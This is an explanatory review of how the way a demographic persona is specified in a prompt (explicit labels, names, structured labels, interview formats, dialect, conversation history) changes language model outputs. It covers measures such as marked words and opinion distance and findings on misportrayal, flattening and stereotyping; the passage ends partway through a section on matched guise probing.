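# How the specification of a demographic persona changes language model outputs

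## What it means to specify a demographic persona

A demographic persona is a description of a person by group membership, such as race, gender or age, given to a large language model to influence its output. Language models continue the text they receive (the prompt), so a description placed before a question can change the answer. Social scientists use these personas to simulate survey respondents, auditors use them to look for discrimination, and developers use them to adapt chatbots to their users. The same person can be presented in a prompt in many ways, and the model's answers depend on which is used.

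In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models a message in which a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. They used four versions of the prompt, each with a different cue that the user was Black. The first opened with a memory note that gave the user's name as Tyrone, and the second with a note that the user is a Black male. The third placed an earlier conversation before the question, in which the user had asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric drive. The fourth rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, so that it began "I done had unexplained weight loss".

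The symptom is identical in all four versions, but none of them conveys only "Black user". Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from each of three published lists, and a name like Tyrone may also suggest an age or a social class. The dialect version signals race but leaves gender open, and they point out that not all Black Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are Black. The Escalade conversation also includes one person's interest in cars. The label comes closest to naming the group alone, but people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. Researchers call all of these cues, meaning words or context that signal group membership to the model.

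### Whose persona it is

In the weight-loss example, the persona describes the user. A persona can also be assigned to the model, as when "You are a Hispanic woman" precedes a survey question. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang et al., 2024) divides the literature the same way, into personalization and role-playing. In this report, a speaker persona is one the model adopts to answer as a member of a group, and a user persona describes the person the model is answering.

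The distinction matters because the same group gap (the difference between a model's outputs for two groups on the same questions) can be a success in one setting and a failure in the other. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about gun laws, a simulated survey in which they agree is inaccurate. By contrast, Tonneau and colleagues kept only health questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, and their salary questions state every legitimate ground for a difference in pay, so any remaining gap counts as bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) concludes that a chatbot has reason to avoid differences based on the associations names carry, because nobody can reliably infer a person's demographics from a name.

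That sorting has exceptions, though. When the persona describes the user, some gaps are medically right. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, concede that extreme tiredness with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack in women, while for most men it would not be an emergency. When the model speaks as the persona, some gaps are unwelcome. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had models write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups and treated differences between the groups as a fault, arguing that there is little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish how real people describe themselves. But they wanted differences when the same personas answered survey questions. Whether a gap is good or bad therefore depends on the task, and each study has to justify its judgment for its own task.

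### The chain of choices

Before choosing a cue, researchers have to decide who belongs to each demographic group. In *Missing the Margins*, a review of 211 papers, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) cite one study that listed the genders as male, female and LGBTQ, and treated Filipino as a racial category separate from Asian. Another study in the review used two genders, man and woman, and four racial groups. A gay Filipino man would be categorized differently in the two studies. Researchers can also set group boundaries after the model answers, as Weeber and colleagues did when they gave models an exact age and then sorted the answers into three age groups: 18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over.

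The cue used to signal a demographic group may not represent that group. Weeber and colleagues accepted a name for a persona when at least 90% of its bearers in North Carolina's voter register had the relevant attribute. The register has no such names for nonbinary people, so the team used names that lean neither male nor female. They then changed the persona's label from "nonbinary" to "unisex", because an ambiguous name does not make its bearer nonbinary. Prompt wording also varies. Lutz and colleagues identified nine common prompt types in a sample of 47 papers.

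The demographic cue can go in the system prompt, where a chatbot's operator puts standing instructions, or in the user's own message. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and demographic variable for statistically significant differences between personas. Names in the system prompt produced such differences in 1 of the 24 combinations, while explicit mentions in the user's message produced them in 20. The team attributes this partly to position, since the user's message comes later, and partly to the possibility that a model treats a user's self-description as a request for tailored advice. Because the type of cue differs along with its position, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of position. Weeber and colleagues also note that Neumann and colleagues (2025) found more bias when the cue was in the system prompt. Position seems to matter, but it is not settled which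 position has the larger effect.

A researcher also has to choose whether to force a yes or no, let the model write freely, or use the probabilities that the model assigns to each option instead of a written answer. Weeber and colleagues chose written answers because those are what users see. Survey researchers often prefer probabilities, which give a whole distribution from a single run.

There is no accepted method for specifying a demographic persona. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which simulates survey answers, notes that the field has no consensus on how to find the best prompt, and therefore uses one fixed template throughout. This makes the study repeatable, but it doesn't show whether another template would have led to the same conclusion.

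### What studies use personas for, and what they report

Advice is the largest use in the review by Sen and colleagues, at 43% of papers, and it includes most audits for bias in medicine, hiring and education. Simulation is second, at 23%. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), survey simulations have converged on specifying country, gender, age and education, and some add income or political ideology. Market researchers also use the method, under the name "silicon samples", and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes demographic prompting as the dominant way to build these synthetic customers. Personas are also used to train and evaluate models. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) cites Nemotron Personas, a large synthetic set made for this purpose.

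A less common use of personas is annotation, where a model labels texts, for instance as offensive or not, the way a member of some group would. Hu and Collier measured how much of the variation between human annotators is explained by traits such as gender, age and education, and *Cultural Misalignment* reports their result as under 10% in most subjective tasks. If the traits explain that little among people, rewording a prompt that contains only those traits can't recover much more.

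Finally, a persona can help define a value target, meaning the preferences or judgments an AI system is meant to match or serve. This is one approach to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build systems that suit people who disagree. The choices above matter more here because the group description becomes part of the system's goal.

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43% aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative of anyone, and about half mentioned no demographic attribute in their main text. In 60%, the interaction was wholly constructed and unlike the way people use chatbots. Because the review searched for the word "persona" in titles and abstracts, its sample includes dialogue research with fictional characters, which had less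 reason to discuss demographic groups. These figures therefore probably make practice look somewhat worse than it is among demographic studies.

The review by Sen and colleagues avoids that problem, because it included only papers that involved demographics, but it found reporting hardly better. On average, 38% of papers that studied a demographic category did not list the subgroups they used, and 36% named no target population. Among papers without a defined population, 45% concluded that models represent people well, compared with 22% of those explicitly about the United States and 11% of the nine that attempted a global population. Some of this difference may come from the coding rather than from vagueness, since the reviewers counted a paper as positive if its method for reducing bias worked, and such papers may have less need to define a population. Still, a claim that a model represents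 people is hard to check if it doesn't say which people. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) reviews 27 articles on a related practice, in which models write user profiles for designers. Nearly all the profiles contained demographic attributes, and the articles rarely compared several models.

### Three measures of the output

Much of the later evidence on free text relies on the marked words method, which Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) introduced in *Marked Personas*. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with requests such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 90 descriptions per group from each model. They then compared each group's word frequencies with those for a reference group that English usage tends to leave unlabelled, here White people for race and men for gender. For each word, the method compares the log-odds of its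 appearing in the two sets of texts, adjusts the result using the word's frequency in the rest of the data so that rare words do not dominate, and divides by the uncertainty to get a z-score. Words with z-scores above 1.96 count as marked. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word must exceed this threshold in comparisons with both the White and the male texts.

An older approach is to count words from a list of known stereotypes. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the Black stereotype list than its Black personas did. The generated texts also contained none of the hostile words on the list, such as "lazy" and "violent", and only pleasant ones like "tall" and "athletic". The marked words method needs no list, so it can find flattering clichés that a list would miss. However, not every marked word is a stereotype. Larger samples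 also produce more statistically significant words, so counts are comparable only between samples of similar size.

Semantic diversity measures how much the texts for one group differ from one another. Lutz and colleagues first remove names and labels that the model merely repeated from the prompt. They then convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and average the distances between all pairs of responses for the same group and prompt type. A low value suggests flattening, which means portraying a group as more uniform than it is. A high value is weaker evidence that the portrayal is accurate, because a model could produce varied descriptions that are all wrong.

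Survey answers allow a direct comparison between models and people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard dataset, OpinionQA, which is built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the distribution of human answers for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. The researchers specified group membership to the models in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short free-text biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. OpinionQA has only the demographic categories used in the polls. Lutz and colleagues could test only 8 of their 15 groups on it because it has no nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents.

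Opinion distance is the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. Santurkar and colleagues measure it by 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. They number the ordered answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, leave out refusals, and give a final hedging answer such as "Neither" the average of the other numbers.

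Suppose a group's answers to a question with three ordered options are distributed as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a model's as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.2 of the probability two steps, from the first answer to the third, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 answer steps. Dividing by the greatest possible distance, N − 1 for N answers, gives a normalized distance of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues report one minus this number, averaged over questions, as alignment. If the model's distribution were (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) instead, the same 0.2 would move only one step, and the normalized distance would be 0.1. A measure that ignores the order of the answers would give both models the same score, even though the second is closer to the group.

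The measure penalizes overconfident models. For the same group, a model that puts all its probability on the group's most common answer, (1, 0, 0), has a normalized distance of 0.35, whereas a model that spreads its probability evenly, and so has no information about the group, gets 0.15. Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-3.3-70B, which gave a single option more than 0.999 of the probability in 88% of cases. Its average opinion distance was worse than that of random answers, but it was good at picking the majority's answer. Whether this model captures what groups believe depends on which of the two readings one takes.

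### Agreement between cues as a test

None of these measures can show by itself that a result concerns the group and not the particular cue. To show that, Tonneau and colleagues and Weeber and colleagues both borrow convergent validity, a principle that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out in 1959. If two questionnaires both measure anxiety, people who score high on one should score high on the other. If a name, a label, a dialect and a conversation all stand for the same group, a model should respond to them in the same way. Campbell and Fiske also required that measures of different things not agree too closely. Here, that means responses to two cues for one group should resemble each other more than responses to the same kind of cue for two different groups.

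Two cues, such as a name and a label, can agree in several ways, and the weaker kinds of agreement are easy to get. Suppose a model answers yes to 60 of 100 health questions without any cue, and to 65 when given either a name or a label. The averages match, but the name may have changed the answers to five questions about chest pain and the label to five about rashes. Tonneau and colleagues therefore compute each question's shift from the uncued answer and correlate the shifts between cues. Even when the correlation is high, the cues can produce different gaps between groups, because the gap is often a small difference between two large, similar numbers, and a slight disagreement between cues can reverse its sign.

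When different cues produce different results, the test does not show which result is right. Researchers can at least compare a model's survey answers with those of human respondents, but they have no such record of how a chatbot should advise a Black user on weight loss when the correct advice is the same for everyone. The effect of each cue can still be real. If a model gives worse advice when questions are written in African American Vernacular English, people who write that way will get worse advice, regardless of how the model responds to the name Tyrone. But researchers cannot justifiably describe either result as the model's behaviour towards Black users in general.

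## Explicit labels, names and the form of the prompt

"A Black man" and "Darnell Pierre" can describe the same persona, but they appear in different kinds of writing. "A Black man" occurs in text about Black men, much of it written by people outside the group. A name often appears beside an article or comment that the named person wrote. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, so a label could steer a model towards what others say about a group, and a name towards what the group's members say.

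Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, use this argument to predict that models will portray a group as outsiders imagine it instead of as its members describe themselves, a fault they call misportrayal. They point out that web text rarely records its author's race, gender or disability, so a model has little chance to learn how members of a group write, though its training data includes plenty of text that mentions the group. They test the models' output but don't count how often insiders and outsiders use each label in the training data, so this part of the argument is plausible but unproven.

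When the researchers asked GPT-4 about immigration and gave it the persona of someone with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border or the faces of people seeking entry, and relied on sounds and descriptions instead. They were looking for answers like this one, which is how a sighted person might imagine a blind person thinking about immigration.

### Insiders, outsiders and four models from 2023

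To detect misportrayal, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States, 200 for each of 16 identities. For each identity, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 non-members answered as they thought a member would. The identities covered three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three disability statuses (attention deficit disorder, impaired vision, and no disability). In July and August 2023, the team put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, and collected 100 answers per identity from each. The prompts told the models to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

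The questions differed in how much identity bears on the answer. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked for political opinions on the topics where the groups differed most in a national election survey, which were healthcare and criminal justice for the racial personas and immigration and guns for the gender personas. The annotation tasks, which the team used only for race and gender, were to judge whether short messages were toxic or to reword them more positively.

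The team converted the answers to embeddings and, for each model answer, found the closest answer by a member and the closest by a non-member. They then tested which of the two distances was smaller on average. Five other measures used average distances, shared words, or ratings of the answers on a five-point scale. With six measures and four models, each persona had 24 comparisons per question.

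On the question about life in America, the "White person" persona was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18, and the non-binary persona in 16. Across the 48 comparisons for the two political questions, the count was 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. All six measures use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be, but a pattern that holds across measures and models is unlikely to come from one unusual metric.

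Wang and colleagues suggest that White people head the first list because White Americans treat their own race as the norm and rarely mention it, so text containing the words "White person" comes disproportionately from others. Text about non-binary people and people with impaired vision also comes disproportionately from outsiders, but in their case because outsiders discuss them often.

There are two reasons for caution about these counts. First, members' and non-members' answers often did not differ significantly, and when the two sets are nearly the same, being slightly closer to one means little. Second, the team found that some participants had probably used a language model to write their answers. One researcher read eight sets of 100 answers and marked 0 as suspicious among women describing themselves but 8 among outsiders describing women. For non-binary people, the counts were 2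 and 6. The team kept these answers in the data. A few machine-written answers among the outsiders could make the outsiders look closer to the models, especially on a measure based on the single closest answer. For men and millennials, more of the suspicious answers came from members than from outsiders.

### What names changed

If labels lead models to misportray groups because outsiders use those labels, replacing them with names should reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues tested this with two names each for Black women (Ebony Washington and Imani Pierre), Black men (Darnell Pierre and DeShawn Washington), White women (Emily Miller and Molly Cook) and White men (Connor Miller and Jake Cook). On the questions about life in America and politics, names usually moved the answers of Black personas closer to what Black participants had written, but did not close the gap, and there were exceptions,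 such as Black men on Llama-2. Names helped less for White men and White women.

The result for Black personas fits the argument better than the result for White ones. The "White person" label had produced the most consistent misportrayal on the question about life in America, so using a name instead should have improved the White personas most. Perhaps "Emily Miller" doesn't signal race to the model, which then answers as an American woman of no particular race. The experiment can't show whether this happened.

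The label and name prompts also gave different instructions. The label prompt asked the model to speak from the perspective of the persona, while the name prompt was "You are [name]. Speak exactly like you are [name]." The team tested four wordings of the label prompt on a question about where Black women like to vacation, and the answers largely overlapped for three of the models. For GPT-3.5, prompts that began "You are" produced different answers from prompts that began "Speak from the perspective of". At least for that model, some of the improvement may be due to the instruction rather than the name.

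Names have a more basic limitation as a remedy, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. No name indicates that a person is non-binary or has impaired vision, and these were the two groups that the models misportrayed on both kinds of question.

### Flattening

The same experiment found that the models' answers for a group varied less than those of its human members. This held across all four models and all the questions, on nearly all of four measures of diversity. When the team sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fill only about three. In describing non-binary life, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns. One human participant said instead that either "he" or "they" was fine, and another said that many people have misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

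Wang and colleagues trace this to the cross-entropy loss, a training penalty that grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next word shrinks. They argue that this penalty rewards the likelier text and so erases differences within a group. By itself, however, the loss rewards reproducing the group's mix of responses. Suppose 60% of a group's members would continue a sentence with A and 40% with B, and the model gives A the probability q and B the rest. Its average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.6. A model that gave A nearly all the probability would receive a large penalty each time B came up.

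A real model can still fall short of that ideal, and later training to follow instructions may narrow its answers further. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra flatness of the two GPT models to this instruction tuning. All four of their models had gone through some form of it, even Wizard Vicuna, whose developer had removed moralizing answers from the training data. The experiment therefore shows that these models flattened groups, but not which stage of training was responsible. The cause affects how far the finding applies to later models. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models to predict web text, but if instruction tuning is the main cause, the problem could get better or worse with each release.

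At the default temperature of 1.0, GPT-4's answers were much less varied than the human ones. Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced more unique words and word pairs than people did, but only because its sentences had stopped making sense, and its answers still varied less than people's on the measures of meaning.

### Variety without demographics

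Some researchers use demographic personas only to get a wider range of answers, for example when asking a model to imagine how a new product might go wrong. Wang and colleagues object that this encourages essentialization, which means treating group membership as a fixed trait that makes people inherently different. GPT-4 produced openings such as "Hey sis" when given a Black woman's persona and "Hey buddy" when given a White man's.

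The researchers tested whether demographic personas were useful for increasing coverage, the number of semantically distinct answers a model gives. They asked for a comment on a friend's plan to move to a new planet, the possible harms of an app that rents out personalities, and views on chatbots in therapy. To keep the comparison equal, each type of persona had three versions with 33 answers each. The race personas, for instance, were compared with three astrological signs. The other types were Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings, and crowdsourced personas of at least five sentences with details such as someone's cat or favourite meal.

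All four models could reach their highest coverage without demographic personas. The crowdsourced personas usually did best, except with Wizard Vicuna, where astrology and Myers-Briggs types did well. Part of the crowdsourced personas' lead on one measure is artificial, because the models repeated details from the personas, such as a cat, in their answers. Wang and colleagues accept that people in different social positions may notice different harms, and an astrological sign would be no substitute for social position. But if the aim is just to get unusual answers, the case for demographic personas is weak.

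### Nine prompts for the same person

The models in that study are now several generations old. Lutz and colleagues compared labels and names again in five newer open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B, OLMo-2-7B and Gemma-3-27B), which have also since been superseded. They did not repeat the comparison with insiders and outsiders, so they can't confirm misportrayal in its original sense. They did add a systematic test of the prompt's form.

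A review of 47 papers found three main ways of assigning a model a role. Thirty papers used a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and 4 used an interview format, in which the prompt contains an interviewer's questions about gender and race and the persona's answers. To signal the group, 26 papers used a plain label and 12 used a structured one that reads like an entry on a form ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"). Only 4 used names. Some papers used more than one method.

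Lutz and colleagues combined the three role formats with the three kinds of cue to make nine prompts, and wrote each in two phrasings. They applied these to 15 groups, one for each combination of five racial or ethnic categories and three genders. The names consisted of a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", with ten surnames for each racial or ethnic category. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 per group and prompt, and answered 100 survey questions for the eight groups that the survey data covers.

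The following table gives the estimated change in the number of marked words when one element of the prompt changes. Marked words are those that distinguish a group's texts from the reference group's.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | OLMo 32B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name instead of plain label | −14.2 | −6.2 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −18.9 |
| Structured instead of plain label | −6.3 | −2.1 | −4.3 | −2.9 | −5.1 |
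| Interview instead of "You are" | −11.6 | −6.1 | −3.7 | −3.5 | −15.3 |
| "Think of" instead of "You are" | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +2.7 |

Names and the interview format reduced marked words in all five models. They also reduced the clichés Lutz and colleagues looked for, such as "resilience" in descriptions of Black personas, "heritage" for all personas except White ones, "faith" for Middle Eastern ones and "gender" for non-binary ones. Names made the texts within a group more varied in all five models, and the interview format did so in three. Rewording a prompt without changing its form had little effect on marked words, and only OLMo-2-7B showed a significant difference between the two phrasings.

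A name may produce fewer clichés partly because it is a weaker signal, since a model that barely registers that Ms. Garcia is Hispanic won't produce Hispanic clichés. That can't explain the result for the structured label, which gives the model exactly the same information as the plain one and still produced fewer marked words in all five models. The kind of text that a phrase resembles seems to matter as well, and "race/ethnicity 'Hispanic'" looks more like a questionnaire than a magazine profile. Lutz and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize a group from its texts, and they take the classifiers' average accuracy, which remained above 90%, as a sign that the texts stayed specific to each group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that separates one group from 14 others of equal size would be right 93% of the time by always answering "no".

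The last row of the table bears on Wang and colleagues' argument because it compares a prompt for an outsider's description ("Think of a Hispanic woman") with a prompt for an insider's ("You are a Hispanic woman"). The third person was slightly worse in one model, slightly better in another, and not significantly different in the other three. It should have been clearly worse if the outsider's perspective produced the stereotypes. So the sources in which a cue occurs may matter, but whether the model is prompted to speak as the persona or about it seems to matter much less.

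Two features of the design could exaggerate the benefits of using names and the interview format. For each set of 100 texts, the name prompts used ten surnames while the explicit prompts used one label, and more varied prompts produce more varied texts. Lutz and colleagues checked this by measuring diversity separately for each surname, and the results barely changed. They describe no such check for marked words. The interview format also often made Gemma drop the persona and answer as an AI assistant, most of all with non-binary personas and every time in some combinations. The team excluded those texts, and having fewer texts reduces the number of statistically significant words, so part of Gemma's apparent improvement in the interview format may come from its refusals.

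### Hispanic personas and Spanish

All the prompts were in English and placed the persona in the United States, but the models sometimes replied in another language, mainly for Hispanic personas. Averaged over models and prompts, 10.5% of the Hispanic self-descriptions were not in English. Lutz and colleagues interpret this as a form of the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, the assumption that members of a minority don't really belong to the country they live in.

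The average hides enormous differences. These are the percentages of Hispanic self-descriptions that were not in English:

| Prompt | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | OLMo 32B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label, "You are" | 13.3 | 8.3 | 72.2 | 31.0 | 36.5 |
| Plain label, "Think of" | 74.2 | 2.8 | 98.8 | 3.8 | 69.5 |
| Plain label, interview | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Structured label, "You are" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 22.8 |
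| Structured label, "Think of" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 10.3 |
| Structured label, interview | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With names, the figure never exceeded 0.2% in any model. A researcher who studied OLMo-2-32B with "Think of a Hispanic woman" would conclude that the model portrays nearly all Hispanic Americans as writing in Spanish, while one who used "Ms. Garcia" would miss the problem. No prompt format is safe for every model. The interview format eliminated the switching in four of the five models, but in Llama-3.1-8B it produced the most. Changing "You are" to "Think of" raised the rate in three models and lowered it in two.

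Many texts mixed the two languages, like a bio that combined "coffee, libros, y buena vibra" with English phrases. The software assigned each text only to its most probable language, so a mostly English text with some Spanish counted as English in these numbers.

### Fewer stereotypes, but not closer opinions

For survey answers, Lutz and colleagues measured opinion distance, where lower is better and random answers score 0.25. The best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of about 0.12 with plain or structured labels in the interview format. With names, its average was about 0.14 in every format, no better than with the ordinary "You are a Hispanic woman" wording. For Black men in the interview format, the distance was 0.10 with a label and 0.12 with a name.

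Switching from a label to a name brought personas' opinions closer to those of their human counterparts only in OLMo-2-32B, by 0.010. It pushed them further away in Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.005, and had no significant effect in the remaining three models. Lutz and colleagues write in their abstract that names can help improve alignment with people's opinions, but these results only weakly support that claim. The evidence for the interview format is stronger, since it reduced the distance in four models, by between 0.006 and 0.019. All of these effects are small compared with the differences between groups. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, Black personas were 0.030 closer to their human counterparts than White personas were.

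The two tasks may favor different prompts because they treat differences between groups in opposite ways. In the self-descriptions, those differences lower a model's score, so a cue that the model only partly picks up does well. In the survey, the model needs to produce the differences, which it can't do if it hasn't picked up the speaker's group. The interview with a label may have performed well on both tasks because it states the group clearly and takes the form of a questionnaire. This explanation is a guess, but either way, a prompt that produces fewer clichés still has to pass a separate test before anyone uses it to estimate opinions.

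### How researchers build a list of names

To signal a group with names, researchers need a record that links names to groups. Wang and colleagues used United States census data to choose first and last names distinctive of each group, and avoided the names of famous people. *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors* (Giorgi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used names to signal age as well, giving each persona a name popular in its decade of birth and excluding names popular in more than one decade. Researchers can also set a threshold, for example by accepting a name only if at least 90% of the people with that name in a voter register belong to the group.

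A threshold like that requires more distinctive names for small groups than for large ones. If a group makes up 20% of the voters on a register, a name must be 36 times as common inside the group as outside for 90% of its bearers to belong to the group, since (0.2 / 0.8) × 36 = 9, and odds of nine to one are 90%. For a group that makes up 70% of the register, a name about four times as common inside as outside is enough. For a group that makes up 1%, the ratio is nearly 900. The threshold also doesn't guarantee that many members of a group have a qualifying name.

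Black and White parents in the United States choose many of the same names, so a list of distinctively Black names leaves out every Black American with a shared name. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes this as selection bias. If the people left out differ from the rest in class, region or family history, the list represents only part of the group.

Lutz and colleagues took their surnames for Black personas from an earlier study: Smalls, Jeanbaptiste, Diallo, Kamara, Pierrelouis, Gadson, Jeanlouis, Bah, Desir and Mensah. Eight of the ten are typical of Haiti or West Africa. They are distinctive because most Black Americans, whose families have been in the country for centuries, share their surnames with White Americans. The models sometimes made wrong inferences from a name's origin. One self-description introduced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old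 history enthusiast from Paris", although the prompt had said that he lived in the United States. In the survey task, the researchers compared these personas' answers with those of Black Americans in general.

### What else a name carries

People infer more than race from a name. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Kevin, which Germans associate with a lower social class. South Indian names often indicate caste. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, and many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet. The associations also shift over time. Giorgi and colleagues observe that the prompt "Your name is Ethel" could suggest an old person, a woman, or both.

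A gap between a model's outputs for Darnell and Connor may therefore reflect race, class, age or some mixture, a problem that explicit labels don't raise in the same form. Using many names helps with part of this problem. Tonneau and colleagues ran 888,000 healthcare prompts for each of their three name lists, compared with about 102,000 for explicit labels. Averaging over so many names removes the peculiarities of any one of them, such as a famous bearer, but not what the names have in common. If most of the distinctively Black names on a list also suggest a lower income, adding more names of the same kind won't remove that suggestion.

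Researchers have measured how reliably names indicate the demographic group of real people. Gautam and colleagues cite a study by Lockhart and others, which compared the race and gender that software guessed from names with the self-reports of nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The software got race wrong for 55–75% of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but for less than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean.

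This problem can also affect persona studies, even though the researcher picks a name to represent a group and so has no real person to misclassify. The model still has to infer the group from the name, and it can make the same mistakes that software does. Using lists of highly distinctive names makes the inference easier but introduces the selection bias described above.

Gautam and colleagues judge a use of names by the claim it supports. They find it acceptable to study what a model associates with the name Marius. They call it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people with supposedly female names, because this harms nobody directly but reinforces the idea that names reveal who people are. They consider it unacceptable to present results about real people based on their names alone. Most name-based persona prompts fall in the middle category, and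 a careful description of the result would mention names ("the model gave worse advice to users with these names") before groups.

Non-binary people are the clearest example of a group that can't be identified by name, even though Gautam and colleagues cite a study in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose a neutral one. Lutz and colleagues instead signaled non-binary gender by putting the title "Mx." before the surname. Their "name" prompts therefore combine an indirect cue for race with a nearly explicit one for gender, and we can learn little about the effect of names themselves from their results for non-binary personas.

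### Labels against names in annotation

Giorgi and colleagues compared labels and names on a task where human groups are known to differ. Earlier studies had found that women, liberals and Black annotators identify more offensive content than others, and that people who use drugs recognize more posts as stigmatizing. The team created 641 personas for each trait, to match the size of one of those studies, and had GPT-4o judge five anti-Black posts and five posts hostile to drug users.

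GPT-4o reproduced all four differences when the prompt used labels. When it used names instead, the difference between Black and White personas was no longer significant, and the difference between women and men shrank from 0.87 to 0.28 standard deviations. Politics and drug use could not be tested this way because names don't signal them. Explicit cues also had the stronger effect in the tests by Weeber and colleagues, where the persona described the user.

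A label can get the direction of a difference between groups right but its size badly wrong, so labels may not be the more accurate cue. In this experiment, the label made Black and White personas differ by 2.15 standard deviations in how many posts they called offensive, and conservative and liberal personas by 4.58. Psychologists usually count 0.8 as large. Part of the reason may be flattening, where personas in the same group answer alike. The measure divides the gap between two groups by the variation within them, so when that variation is small, even a modest gap looks huge. Wang and colleagues also found that models exaggerated the differences between identities, even more than human outsiders did when they imitated a group.

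The two studies had different results for annotation. Wang and colleagues found only minimal differences between personas when they asked about toxic messages. Giorgi and colleagues also used one of those messages, about not getting government benefits "just for being white", among their five. However, only one of Wang and colleagues' three messages was anti-Black, and they analysed written explanations from older models instead of counting yes-or-no judgments.

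The missing racial difference with names also has more than one possible explanation. Only 13% of the personas were Black (about 83 of 641), so a small effect could have gone undetected, though not one close to the size of the label's effect. GPT-4o may not have taken a name like Jermaine Washington as a sign that the annotator was Black. Or it may have made the connection and rated the posts the same way anyway, which would usually be the right behaviour for a chatbot answering a real Jermaine Washington. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish between these last two possibilities.

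## Dialect and conversation history

Many chatbot users give neither a demographic label nor a name, so the model has only their writing to go on. Their grammar and spelling, and the subjects they raised earlier in the conversation, can indicate a demographic group without naming it. Researchers have used both kinds of cue to look for bias.

### Matched guise probing

The usual test for dialect comes from sociolinguistics, where people in a matched guise experiment listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. In the strictest version, the same person makes both recordings, so any difference in the judgments must come from the language and not the voice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models and called it matched guise probing in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability,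 and criminality*, which later appeared in *Nature*.

They took 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They inserted each text into prompts such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be', and recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective on a list as the next word. They repeated this with several wordings of the prompt. An adjective's association with AAVE is the average, over all pairs of texts, of

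log [ p(adjective after the AAVE text) / p(adjective after the standard text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after a tweet in AAVE and 0.002 after its translation into standard English, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A logarithm of zero means the dialect made no difference, and a negative one means the adjective is more likely after the standard English version.

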